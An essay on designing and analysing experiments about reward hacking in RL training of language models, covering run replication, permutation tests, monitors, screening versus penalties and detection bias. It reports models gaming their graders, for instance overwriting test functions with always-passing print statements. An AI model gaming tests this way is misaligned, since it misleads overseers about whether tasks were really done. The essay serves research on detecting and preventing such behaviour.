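When withdrawing a treatment is impractical or unethical, behavioural researchers can use a multiple-baseline design instead of a reversal design. They introduce the treatment in one context at a time and check that behaviour changes only where the treatment has begun. *Clinical Animal Behaviour* explains both designs, which Baer and colleagues describe in a paper. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that this paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, founded in the late 1960s.

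Researchers could start a dozen training runs with the loophole closed and randomly assign the step at which it opens in each run, such as 0, 100, 200 or 300. If hacking begins soon after the loophole opens in every group, an event at a fixed point in training can't explain it. No run has to unlearn hacking, so carry-over from earlier hacking isn't a problem.

If the delay between the loophole opening and the model hacking shrinks as the opening gets later, then honest training alone makes a model quicker to exploit a loophole. The runs with late openings would also serve as the control that the reward-switch experiment lacked, because their models would have practised honestly for hundreds of steps without being rewarded for a hack.

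## How many training runs are enough

Training one model with a loophole and one without isn't enough to show whether the loophole caused a difference between them. Grading more answers, even a million from each model, can't make up for having only one run with the loophole.

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert defined it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984) as testing statistically for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment or the replicates are not independent. Suppose a biologist warms one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The samples can show that the ponds differ, but the ponds may have differed before the warming. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential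 statistics.

Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the idea of pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and independence. Hurlbert himself wrote, twenty years after proposing the idea, that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow a valid test. What counts as a replicate depends on what received the treatment and on what the researchers claim. Vaid assigned planted cheats to individual sessions of already trained models, so each session was a replicate, and many sessions could support a claim about one model. When researchers open a loophole for a whole training run, the run is the replicate, however many answers they grade.

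### What 3,000 answers are worth

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment and then measure individual patients, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. They allow for this with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r**

In a training experiment, n is the number of graded answers per run, and r is the correlation between answers from the same run. It equals the share of total variance that comes from differences between runs. If all runs in an arm have the same hack rate, r is 0. If each run hacks either always or never, r is 1, and grading more than one answer per run adds no information.

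Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With three runs of 1,000 answers each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 500.5, so the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as six independent ones. Grading 10,000 answers per run would not help, because this number of independent answers can never exceed the number of runs divided by r, which is six here.

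The variance of an arm's average hack rate shows the same limit. If B is the variance between runs, W the variance within a run and R the number of runs, then:

**variance of the arm's mean = B/R + W/(R × n)**

Suppose runs average a 50% hack rate, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. Then the variance between runs, B, is 0.04, and the average variance of answers within a run, W, is 0.21. Three runs with 1,000 graded answers each give a standard error of 11.58 points for the average hack rate, and grading 10,000 answers per run only reduces it to 11.55. Twelve runs with 250 graded answers each reduce it to 5.83 points, with the same total of 3,000 graded answers as the first design.

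For a fixed budget, the best number of test answers per run is the square root of [(cost of a run ÷ cost of an answer) × (1 − r)/r]. A run in the overwrite-tests study generated 51,200 answers during training, so it cost at least as much as that many test answers. If it cost exactly that much and r were 0.5, the best number would be about 226. Beyond that, money would be better spent on another run than on more answers.

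### Comparing whole runs

A permutation test treats each run as a single observation. If the treatment has no effect, every run would have had the same hack rate in either arm, so the labels "treated" and "control" are arbitrary. The researchers list every way of dividing the runs into two arms and calculate the difference in hack rate between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. The test works for any distribution of outcomes, provided that the runs were randomly assigned or are otherwise interchangeable.

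Data from *Why2Speak* (2026) show how the test works. The paper trained a language model with RL three times under each of two rewards, and scored how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The scores were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with a reward for accuracy, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with a reward for faithfulness. The averages differ by 0.056. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and 10 of them give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.50. Yet each of the six runs, including the one with the negative score, showed a statistically significant effect compared with its own controls. A team with a single run per reward could have reported a significant result in either direction.

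Six runs can be divided into two arms of three in 20 ways. A two-sided permutation test always counts at least two of these, the actual division and the same division with the arms swapped. With three runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so even the largest effect can't get below the usual 0.05 threshold. The next table shows how this changes with more runs. Its last column assumes that each treated run has a 60% chance of learning to hack and that no control run does.

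| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value | Chance of reaching p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 13% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 34% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 83% |

This chance of detecting a real effect is the experiment's power. Four runs per arm can produce a significant result, but in this example they would miss a very large effect seven times out of eight.

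Blocking reduces the number of ways to divide the runs into treated and control, because the test can only swap labels in ways that the assignment could have produced. If a team trains one treated and one control model each week for three weeks, only eight assignments are possible, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. The team would need six such pairs to get a p-value below 0.05.

A p-value of 0.10 from three runs per arm doesn't always mean that the evidence is weak. In the overwrite-tests study, the arms differed by about 79 points, and researchers could see how the reward encouraged an exploit that the untrained model hardly ever used. The permutation test doesn't account for that background knowledge, which makes chance a poor explanation. Smaller or more surprising effects don't have this additional support.

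### When a run either hacks or doesn't

RL often either amplifies a hack until the hack dominates or never finds it, so the hack rates of the runs in one arm can form two clusters. If five runs end at 80% and five at 0%, the average is 40%, but none of the models hacks at that rate.

A t-test also works badly on such data. It estimates the uncertainty from the spread between runs, and a few all-or-nothing runs can easily agree by chance. If each run has a 60% chance of hacking, three runs will all give the same outcome 28% of the time. Their spread will then be close to zero, and the t-test will greatly understate the uncertainty. *CRAX* (2026) found a similar problem in RL on simulated control tasks, without language models. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to agree.

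Results are more informative when they include how many runs took up the hack, when they did so, and how often those runs hacked afterwards. This requires defining when a run has taken up the hack. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacked answers outnumber correct ones during training, or once the model's accuracy falls below half its starting level. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

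The number of successful runs should come with a confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) estimates the chance that a new seed will succeed using the Wilson interval, which suits proportions near 0% or 100%. When all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. If three out of three succeeded, it would run from about 44% to 100%, which is far from showing that the treatment always works.

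Researchers can compare two counts with Fisher's exact test, the permutation test for yes-or-no outcomes. In Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs, all ten hacked on hard problems and six of ten hacked on easier ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. In the *hacktrace* comparison, seven of ten runs hacked in one arm and two of ten in the other, which gives about 0.07. Both differences may well be real, but ten seeds per arm were not enough to establish either from the counts alone.

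Recording when hacking begins can add information that the counts leave out. Wong and colleagues report that it began about 70 steps later on the easiest problems than on the hardest (p < 0.001). Runs that never hack have no starting step, so *SimHack* assigns them the last step of training, which understates how long they might have gone without hacking. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, treats these times as minimums instead.

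### The test in the overwrite-tests study

The original overwrite-tests study compared each countermeasure with models trained without the loophole, using three seeds per arm. For each test problem, the researchers averaged the scores of 30 answers per arm, ten from each of the three models. They then ran a paired t-test on these averages across the problems.

This test is a reasonable way to check whether these three trained models would still hack more than those three on new problems of the same kind, and pairing removes differences in difficulty between problems. But it can't tell us whether the countermeasure would work in a fourth training run, because the runs are averaged first, which removes the variation between them. For example, three runs that each hack in 15% of their answers can give exactly the same problem averages as two runs that never hack and one that hacks in 45%.

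One countermeasure averaged about 15% hacking because one of its three runs began hacking. A paired t-test across the 113 test problems would almost certainly find a significant difference between 15% and zero. But comparing one run out of three with none out of three using Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1. The countermeasure may well fail a third of the time, but three runs are too few to distinguish that rate from a much higher or lower one.

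The researchers warned that single runs could behave unusually, and the abstract of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* lists variability across training runs as a challenge. Their later paper uses ten seeds and reports the share of runs that hack, which is a much better basis for claims about training. But ten runs of Qwen3-4B in one coding environment can't show what would happen with another model or loophole, so broader claims also need replication across models and environments.

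An analyst who wants to generalise to both new runs and new problems can use a mixed model, which separately estimates variation between runs and variation between problems. With only three runs, the estimate of variation between runs would be very rough, so a mixed model can't make up for having too few runs.

### How much do training runs differ?

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls the sampling of answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. When the paper retested models under standard conditions, several reported gains from RL were too small to distinguish from noise.

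These figures are often relevant to training experiments, but they measure variation from testing, because the nine models were already finished. More questions or repeated tests would reduce that variation. The study can show that one released model is better than another, but not that training again with the same recipe would produce another good model.

Newer work has measured variation between training runs directly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds and got scores up to 7.7 points apart, a wider gap than any change to the data or recipe had produced. The paper recommends measuring this spread before testing such changes, but warns that the 7.7-point figure comes from one configuration and may not apply to others.

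*SimHack* has the best evidence, with 305 runs on the overwrite-tests loophole. It trained Qwen3-4B with eight recipes, ten times each, and kept the order of the problems the same within each recipe. It then repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median step at which hacking started in one half to predict the median in the other. The prediction was wrong by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the worst recipe. One recipe had an error of zero, probably because most of its runs never reached the hacking threshold and so were assigned the same final step. Without that recipe, the average error is about 27%. Even five runs with the same data in the same order therefore give only a rough idea of when hacking starts.

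Some procedures vary less between runs. The five repeated finetunes by Højmark and colleagues, which shared most of their documents, ended within four points of each other. With only about 200 to 245 usable answers per model, sampling error alone could explain a spread that small. The contrast with *SimHack* suggests that a team should measure the variation in its own set-up before deciding how many runs to do.

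### Choosing the number of runs

For an outcome without separate clusters, a standard approximation gives the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

**runs per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ difference to detect)²**

With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 64, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

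Repeated testing does little to reduce the number of training runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared small RL agents with and without memory in a grid world. A paired comparison needed 43 seeds to detect a 5-point difference in scores. Testing every run three times lowered this only to 36, because most of the variation came from training. The choice of outcome measure mattered more. Averaging performance over the whole learning curve cut the number to nine, while using a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent had learned the task raised it to 369.

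However, a hack rate averaged over training also depends on when hacking starts. A treatment that only delays hacking would lower the average, even if every model ended up hacking just as much. This measure is therefore suitable only if the delay itself matters.

*CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond five bring little benefit on most tasks. The half-width of its 95% confidence intervals fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Stopping at five is reasonable when ranking methods that differ a lot, but it would be too few to tell whether a suspected cause raises the chance of hacking from 20% to 40%.

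### Decisions to make before training

Even with enough runs, a team can mislead itself by choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against this by recording the main choices in advance, ideally in a public, dated document. A training experiment needs to specify how runs are assigned, how failures are handled, what counts as a hacking run, which comparison is the main one and when to stop adding runs. A team that adds seeds until the p-value falls below 0.05 will find an effect more than 5% of the time when none exists.

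Preregistration makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. Gao had recorded what a threshold applied to, so readers can see that Gao compared the wrong quantity with it.

The choice of checkpoint needs care because hacking can spread within a few dozen steps. In the overwrite-tests study, hacking took hold at around step 80 to 100. A test at step 60 would have made the loophole look harmless, and the result of a test at step 90 would have depended largely on luck. Picking each run's worst checkpoint would exaggerate hacking, and doing this only in the treated arm could create a false effect. Testing every run at the same final step is safer, although a single checkpoint can be noisy. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, scores for one kind of RL agent typically varied by 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints of a run, so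 the paper averages over late checkpoints.

Multiple comparisons cause a similar problem. If a team tests 20 suspected causes that have no effect, using independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. A permutation test with five runs per arm can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no result could pass, but one with six runs per arm can reach 0.0022. A team with a small budget will usually learn more by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

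### Showing that a suspected cause has no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that a treatment has no effect, because a very small experiment will rarely find anything significant. The overwrite-tests study risked this error because it counted a countermeasure as successful if hacking was not significantly higher, and coding performance not significantly lower, than in models trained without the loophole. A noisier experiment is more likely to meet that standard.

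In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the arms differ by a meaningful amount. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the arms are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin of zero, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

Suppose the equivalence margin is 10 points either way, the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and the hacking rate is 3 points higher in the treated arm than in the control arm. With three runs per arm, the interval runs from about −6 to 12 points. This shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence, since an effect of 11 points is still plausible. With ten runs per arm, the interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, and the team can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin.

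All-or-nothing outcomes require more runs. If a model hacks in none of three runs, the Wilson interval for the chance of a hack in the next run extends up to 56%. After ten runs without a hack, it extends up to 28%. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, a team needs 29 runs without a hack.

### More runs or a larger model?

Slightly longer versions of the overwrite-tests run, on five H200 chips, cost about $60 each, so the basic three-hour run on four chips probably costs roughly $40. At that price, ten runs in each of two arms would cost about $800, and the 29 clean runs about $1,200. Many academic groups can afford this, but nobody is likely to repeat the full training of a frontier model ten times.

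Smaller models allow more replication. In *SimHack*, a run with Qwen3-4B used about 49 hours on older A100 chips, and a run with Qwen3-0.6B used about 13. The compute for ten runs of the larger model is enough for about 37 of the smaller one. The smaller model is a good choice only if it can find the exploit and the cause being tested works in much the same way in both models.

*SimHack* gives some evidence that results from a small model can carry over to a larger one. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, set its starting point by testing the untrained 4B model, and used it to predict when hacking would start in the 4B model. Across the eight recipes, the predictions missed the real median by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions from five actual runs of the 4B model.

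However, both models come from the same family and were trained on the same problems with the same loophole. The simulator also predicted when hacking would start, which is easier to transfer to another model than the effect of a new treatment. A sensible plan is to estimate the effect with many runs of a small model, write down a predicted range for a larger one, and spend the remaining money on a few large runs to test that prediction. If the large runs fall well outside the predicted range, the small model was a poor substitute, and more small runs won't make it a better one.

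## How training can create or hide an apparent cause

Adding runs reduces chance errors, but not an error that every run in an arm shares. Training can produce several shared errors. Unlike a plot of barley, which gets its fertiliser however it grows, a model in RL earns a reward for an exploit only if it happens to try it. The model also learns from answers it wrote itself and starts with habits from earlier training.

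### Runs that never find the loophole

Researchers who open a loophole only offer the treatment. A run takes it once the model writes an answer that uses the loophole and the grader accepts that answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* measures how often this should happen with a quantity called exposure:

**exposure = answers per step × share that try the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts**

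Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the short strings that can fool a judge in only 19 of 174,760 answers to mathematics problems. At that rate, a judge that accepted all of them would reward about eight in a 300-step run with 256 answers per step. In the runs where hacking took hold, judges had first rewarded the exploit between 234 and 804 times. Hacking did not take hold in three control runs with the most vulnerable judge, and a team that had done only those runs could have concluded that the judge was safe. When the researchers planted the strings in the model's fine-tuning data, so that it tried them more often, hacking took hold in all three matching runs.

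A loophole can also stay hidden when a different exploit fills most of the answers and leaves little room for others. In two runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that had taken over, and another replaced it, only 10 steps later than the original had taken over in one run and 20 in the other. Closing only the first loophole would therefore have seemed to make almost no difference, and the second would have seemed harmless while the first was open.

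A model can take many training steps to discover a behaviour it can exploit for reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes eight settings, each with a judge that gave a bonus for one known bias. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six settings and never began in the other two, which the paper tentatively attributes to the rarity of the rewarded behaviour. Hacking tended to start earlier where the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. This comparison excludes the two settings without hacking, which have no starting step, so it covers only biases that the model discovered.

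The same experiment separates the discovery of an exploit from its later spread. Once hacking began, it spread quickly in five of the six settings. The sixth rewarded a rigid text format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other biases. A treatment could therefore speed up discovery without affecting spread, or the reverse.

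A run can also be too short. The pilot runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million.

### Counting runs as assigned

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients don't take their pills. Leaving these patients out can bias the results, because they differ from the patients who do take them. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the men themselves must have differed. Trial researchers therefore use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment.

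Dropping the runs that never found a loophole creates the same bias. In a hypothetical example, 60% of runs produce varied answers and will find a loophole if one is open, while the other 40% produce uniform answers and will never find one. The outcome is how often the finished model cheats on a separate set of tasks.

| | Varied runs (60%) | Uniform runs (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | 20% | 5% | 14% |
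| Loophole open | 30% | 5% | 20% |

Comparing the arms as assigned gives an effect of 6 points, and the true effect on the runs that find the loophole is 10 points. If the researchers drop the runs in the treatment arm that didn't find the loophole, they get 16 points (30% minus 14%). They can't drop the matching control runs because nobody can tell which control runs would have found the loophole if it had been open. If they compare the runs that found it with those that didn't, they get 25 points.

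The assigned comparison can still recover the effect of exposure:

**effect on runs that find the loophole = effect of assignment ÷ share that find it**

Here, dividing 6 by 0.6 gives the correct 10 points. The calculation assumes that an open loophole has no effect on a run that never finds it, so "finding" has to mean the first rewarded hack, not the point at which hacking dominates. In the overwrite-tests study, a full run would include about 46 attempts even at the untrained model's low rate, so most runs probably earned some reward from the loophole. In the later experiment with ten seeds, four of the ten runs on easier problems never developed a hacking habit. Excluding them as "unexposed" would probably remove real cases in which hacking was rewarded but did not become a habit.

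The effect of assignment includes the chance that the model never finds the flaw, so developers need it when deciding whether to fix an environment. Researchers who want to know what rewarded hacking does to a model need the effect of exposure.

Researchers can also randomise how easily a run finds the exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did this by planting strings in the fine-tuning data at three doses. In the main group of runs, a string took hold in none of 112 cases at a dose of 0.3% of the data, in 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and in 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), partly because the strings compete and each run yields only one or two successes. Planting all the strings also replaced about a quarter of the examples, which changed the starting model substantially. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two strings,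 at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and the one with the higher exposure took hold first every time.

### When the model writes its own training data

In RL, unlike supervised fine-tuning, a model's behaviour determines which answers it learns from, and those answers change its later behaviour, so a small early difference can grow. Suppose the odds of a hack double every ten steps, and one run starts with hacks in 0.1% of its answers and another with 0.4%. By step 80, their hack rates are 20% and 51%. By step 150, they are 97% and 99%. A treatment whose only effect was this small initial difference would look powerful at step 80 and irrelevant at step 150. Plotting every run's hack rate throughout training avoids judging the treatment by a single step.

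In the main runs, the winning strings collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate predicted from their starting exposure. In the six later runs, the rate was 2.1 to 3.4 times the prediction, and hacking took hold after 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps. In three of those six, the other planted string had replaced the winner by step 300, so a test at the end of training would have found a different exploit from the one that started the hacking.

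A model that finds an exploit early in training won't necessarily use it more as training continues. On hard problems, exploit strings that earned about two rewards per step at the start could become more common. On easy problems, strings that earned up to nine per step did not, because so many honest answers also earned the reward. The easy and hard problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

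#### Hacking that stops and comes back

*From Rebound to Remedy*, from April 2026, followed this competition between honest and dishonest reward more closely. The researchers gave Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write access to the function that tests their code, without suggesting that they use it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. Training went through three phases:

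- In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers rewrote the tests. The new tests contained checks that the model's own program failed, so the rewriting earned little.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the model mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but medium and hard problems were usually beyond it.
- After about step 25, it rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that always pass, and hacking took over.

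The pattern appeared with five seeds for each model. By the end, Phi hacked in 99.9% of its test answers and Llama in 78.9%.

The temporary fall in hacking midway through training could easily mislead an experimenter. A team that introduced a countermeasure at step 10 might credit it for the fall, although hacking falls at that point anyway. The team could catch this mistake by comparing the results with control runs trained for the same number of steps. A team that stopped at step 20 would conclude that the loophole was harmless, and would need longer runs to see that hacking returns.

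The researchers suspected that hacking returned because honest work earned too little reward. They first switched to easier problems. Phi kept solving these honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, returned to hacking. This result is only suggestive, because easier problems differ from harder ones in other ways. The researchers then kept the problems the same and capped the number of correct answers that could count in each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Tighter caps brought hacking back sooner in both models.

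The researchers set the cap themselves, so this is good evidence that scarce honest reward speeds up the return of hacking. But a tighter cap also gives the model less to learn from, so some of the effect may come from weaker programming ability. Applying the same cap to a copy of the model with more coding practice would vary ability while keeping the honest reward roughly fixed. The paper also suggests that the honest phase taught the models how to write a better exploit. This is a guess, because a few rewrites with print statements may have been present from the start and then become more common. Counting those rewrites in the first ten steps would help to test it.

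Harder problems, stricter tests or a lower learning rate could all increase hacking in the same way, without making the loophole any easier to use. Researchers who want to measure the total effect of such a change should not correct for this. To find out whether the change has any other effect, they can adjust the difficulty so that both arms earn honest reward at a similar rate.

A stricter method would train the control on the treated run's own answers but score them with a sound grader, so that only the rewards differed between the arms. Animal researchers use a similar "yoked" control, in which one animal receives the events that another animal's behaviour produced. Training the control model this way can make RL unstable, because it would be learning from answers it might never have written.

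### Penalties and screening

Changing the reward usually changes several other things too. The overwrite-tests study compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A penalty lowers the reward for a flagged answer, while screening removes the answer from the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalised models hacked about 0% of the time and the screened models 0.9%.

The 0.9% is surprising because no hack contributed to those updates. Screening removed answers that hacked successfully but kept correct answers that also overwrote the test function. These unnecessary overwrites became more common. The researchers think such correlated behaviour can promote hacking indirectly, much as the reasoning in honest examples may have done for GPT-4o-mini.

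Screening also shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor eventually removed more than half of the answers, which gave more weight to any hack it missed. Five missed hacks would make up 2% of a batch of 256 answers, but 9% if screening removed 200 of the others. A screening arm therefore differs from its control in the amount of training data as well as in whether hacks earn reward.

Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. If each method had 15 runs (five monitors with three seeds each), Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.33. Screening may well be riskier, but we can't conclude that from these counts alone.

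The penalty run that failed had a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, and simple arithmetic explains much of the failure. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points and an honest failure 0.5. If the monitor detects a share d of hacks and subtracts a penalty P, then:

**average reward for a hack = 3.5 − d × P**

With d = 0.9 and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, still more than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would lower this to −0.1. The failed run is therefore evidence against a penalty of 3 with that monitor, not against penalties in general. A larger penalty would also take more points from the honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags.

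Monitors can lose accuracy during training as the model's answers change. Accuracy measured before training therefore may not describe the treatment that a run received, so researchers should keep measuring it at regular intervals during the run.

With perfect monitors, screening and penalties both produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected. At equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved programming ability slightly better than penalties, by 2.3 points. The abstract of *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* makes a weaker claim, that the best countermeasures perform comparably to training without the loophole.

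Sham versions of both treatments would help to separate these effects. Sham screening would discard the same number of answers at each step, chosen at random from those the monitor had not flagged. Sham penalties would apply the same number of deductions to randomly chosen answers. If sham screening also made hacking more likely, the smaller batch would be a plausible cause.

### Matching on compute, ability and attempts

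Two runs with the same number of steps may use different amounts of computation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a run took 2.7 hours when a string took over, because the answers became short, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. With equal computing time, the hacking runs would train for at least twice as many steps. When testing a loophole, it is usually better to match steps than computing time, because the shorter answers are a result of the hacking. If a treatment adds computation, such as extra fine-tuning, the control should get an equal amount of ordinary training.

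Researchers might match checkpoints on programming ability after training, so that ability can't explain a difference in gaming, but this is riskier because an open loophole can stop a model from learning to program. In the rebound study, Phi solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems after training with write access and 15.2% after training without it. A control checkpoint that solved only 1.2% might not exist, and if it did, it would probably have had much less training. Selecting checkpoints by something the treatment has changed creates the same kind of bias as dropping runs that never found the loophole. It is safer to vary ability before the treatment, for example by giving some copies extra honest practice and then randomly opening the loophole within each group.

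A fair comparison also gives each model the same number of attempts. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that allow an RL-trained model many attempts at a problem but its base model only one or a few. They retested published models with the same number of attempts, answer checker and family of prompts. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. Some other scores hardly changed, and others rose by several points. Tu, Wu and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to the test set-up, because the original reports had also used different measures.

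Giving models unequal numbers of attempts can make a treatment appear to cause gaming when it doesn't. If a model hacks in 5% of its answers, the chance of at least one hack is 5% in one attempt but about 40% in ten. An experimenter who gave the treated model ten attempts and the control model one would find a large effect even if the two models were identical. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting results against the number of attempts, with at least three seeds.

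Training can also change how many tasks a model attempts. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left 81. A model that attempts more tasks has more opportunities to game them. Tu and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the questions that both models attempted. This check is useful, but the shared questions are a selected set, because they exclude any that either model did not attempt.

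### What the model already knew

A control model may have encountered exploits before the experiment, in its pretraining text or in earlier RL. The experiment then measures the effect of additional exposure, which may look close to zero if the model has already learned most of what the treatment could teach it. Drug trials have a similar problem when some control patients obtain the drug elsewhere, which makes the measured effect smaller.

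Choosing a model without earlier RL is only a partial solution. The rebound study used Phi and Llama for that reason, but many of the models' answers rewrote the tests from the first step. The tendency must have come from earlier training, though it may have been just a habit of writing tests alongside a solution. After RL without write access, the two models hacked only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time when given access in the final test. The control training probably weakened the habit, so the difference between the trained arms is not the same as the change from the original model. Testing the untrained model in the same way would show both.

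#### Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS

Model families can respond differently to the same training. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When the prompt didn't ask for them, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A difference in ability probably doesn't explain this gap, because the two models succeeded equally often when asked for exploits.

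The slow learning in the group's earlier RL runs fits this result. In one run with a Qwen 3 model, the gap between the scores from a flawed grader and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader's weaker tests missed.

Fine-tuning on examples of hacking barely changed Qwen 3's unprompted behaviour but changed GPT-OSS's much more. A team that tested only one of these models could have drawn a conclusion that was right for that model but wrong for the other. EleutherAI chose the fine-tuning data but didn't control the other differences between the models, which include pretraining text, size and earlier RL, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

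Qwen 3 models don't resist hacking in every environment. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests in the overwrite-tests study. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, where models had write access to the tests, Qwen3-4B ended up hacking 79.0% of the time and Qwen3-8B 75.2%. Exploit and model family therefore interact, because the effect of training depends on both. Khalifa and colleagues also found large differences between models within a single environment.

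Researchers can check for some kinds of earlier exposure before training. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with truncated MATH-500 problems, which again suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen them before. As a control, they also tested the model on general factual questions. It had no such advantage there, so a general ability to complete questions doesn't explain its score. A similar test for exploits would show an untrained model part of a grader's code and count how often it completes an exploit. A high rate would suggest that the model in the control arm already knows some exploits.

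To support a claim about models in general, researchers need to run the same experiment in several model families, randomly opening or closing the loophole within each one. The families serve as blocks, and researchers should report the effect in each as well as the average. Families are not fully independent if one was trained on another's answers, as OLMo was.

To find out whether earlier exposure explains a difference between model families, researchers would have to randomise that exposure too. They could pretrain small models from scratch on the same text, adding documents about exploits for a randomly chosen half of the models, and then give every model the same RL with an open loophole.

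## Measuring whether gaming has changed

Random assignment makes the arms of an experiment comparable, but researchers may still catch a larger share of the hacks in one arm than in the other. This problem, which medical researchers call detection bias, can lead them to find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

### Attempted and successful hacks

The best measure of gaming is an exact check of whether the model really did the task, hidden from the model and not used in training, like the one in *Countdown-Code*. Researchers should also avoid using this check for smaller decisions, such as which checkpoint to keep, because selecting checkpoints that do well on it turns it into another proxy.

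Even an exact check can mislead if it counts only the hacks that work:

**successful hacks = share of answers that attempt a hack × share of attempts that succeed**

Suppose a model attempts a hack in 40% of its answers and three-quarters of the attempts succeed, which gives a hack rate of 30%. A treatment then damages the model's programming ability, so only a quarter of the attempts succeed. The hack rate falls to 10%, although the model tries to hack as often as before. A small model can also look honest because most of its attempts to hack fail.

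Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reduced this problem by including exploits that need little skill. In one multiple-choice task, they told the model in the prompt that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer, so the model only had to choose it. Such tasks allow a fairer comparison of weak and strong models, but the researchers acknowledge that these tasks may miss the more complex hacks that strong models can carry out.

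Counting attempts takes more judgement, because a failed hack can look like an ordinary bug. In the coding tasks, the same team also had a language model check the submitted code for special cases, which can reveal attempts that didn't pass every test. It also helps to explicitly ask the model in each arm to hack, as EleutherAI did with Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. If the treated model tries and fails, lower ability may explain its lower hack rate, but a refusal gives no information about its ability.

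### When a judge misses more hacks in one arm

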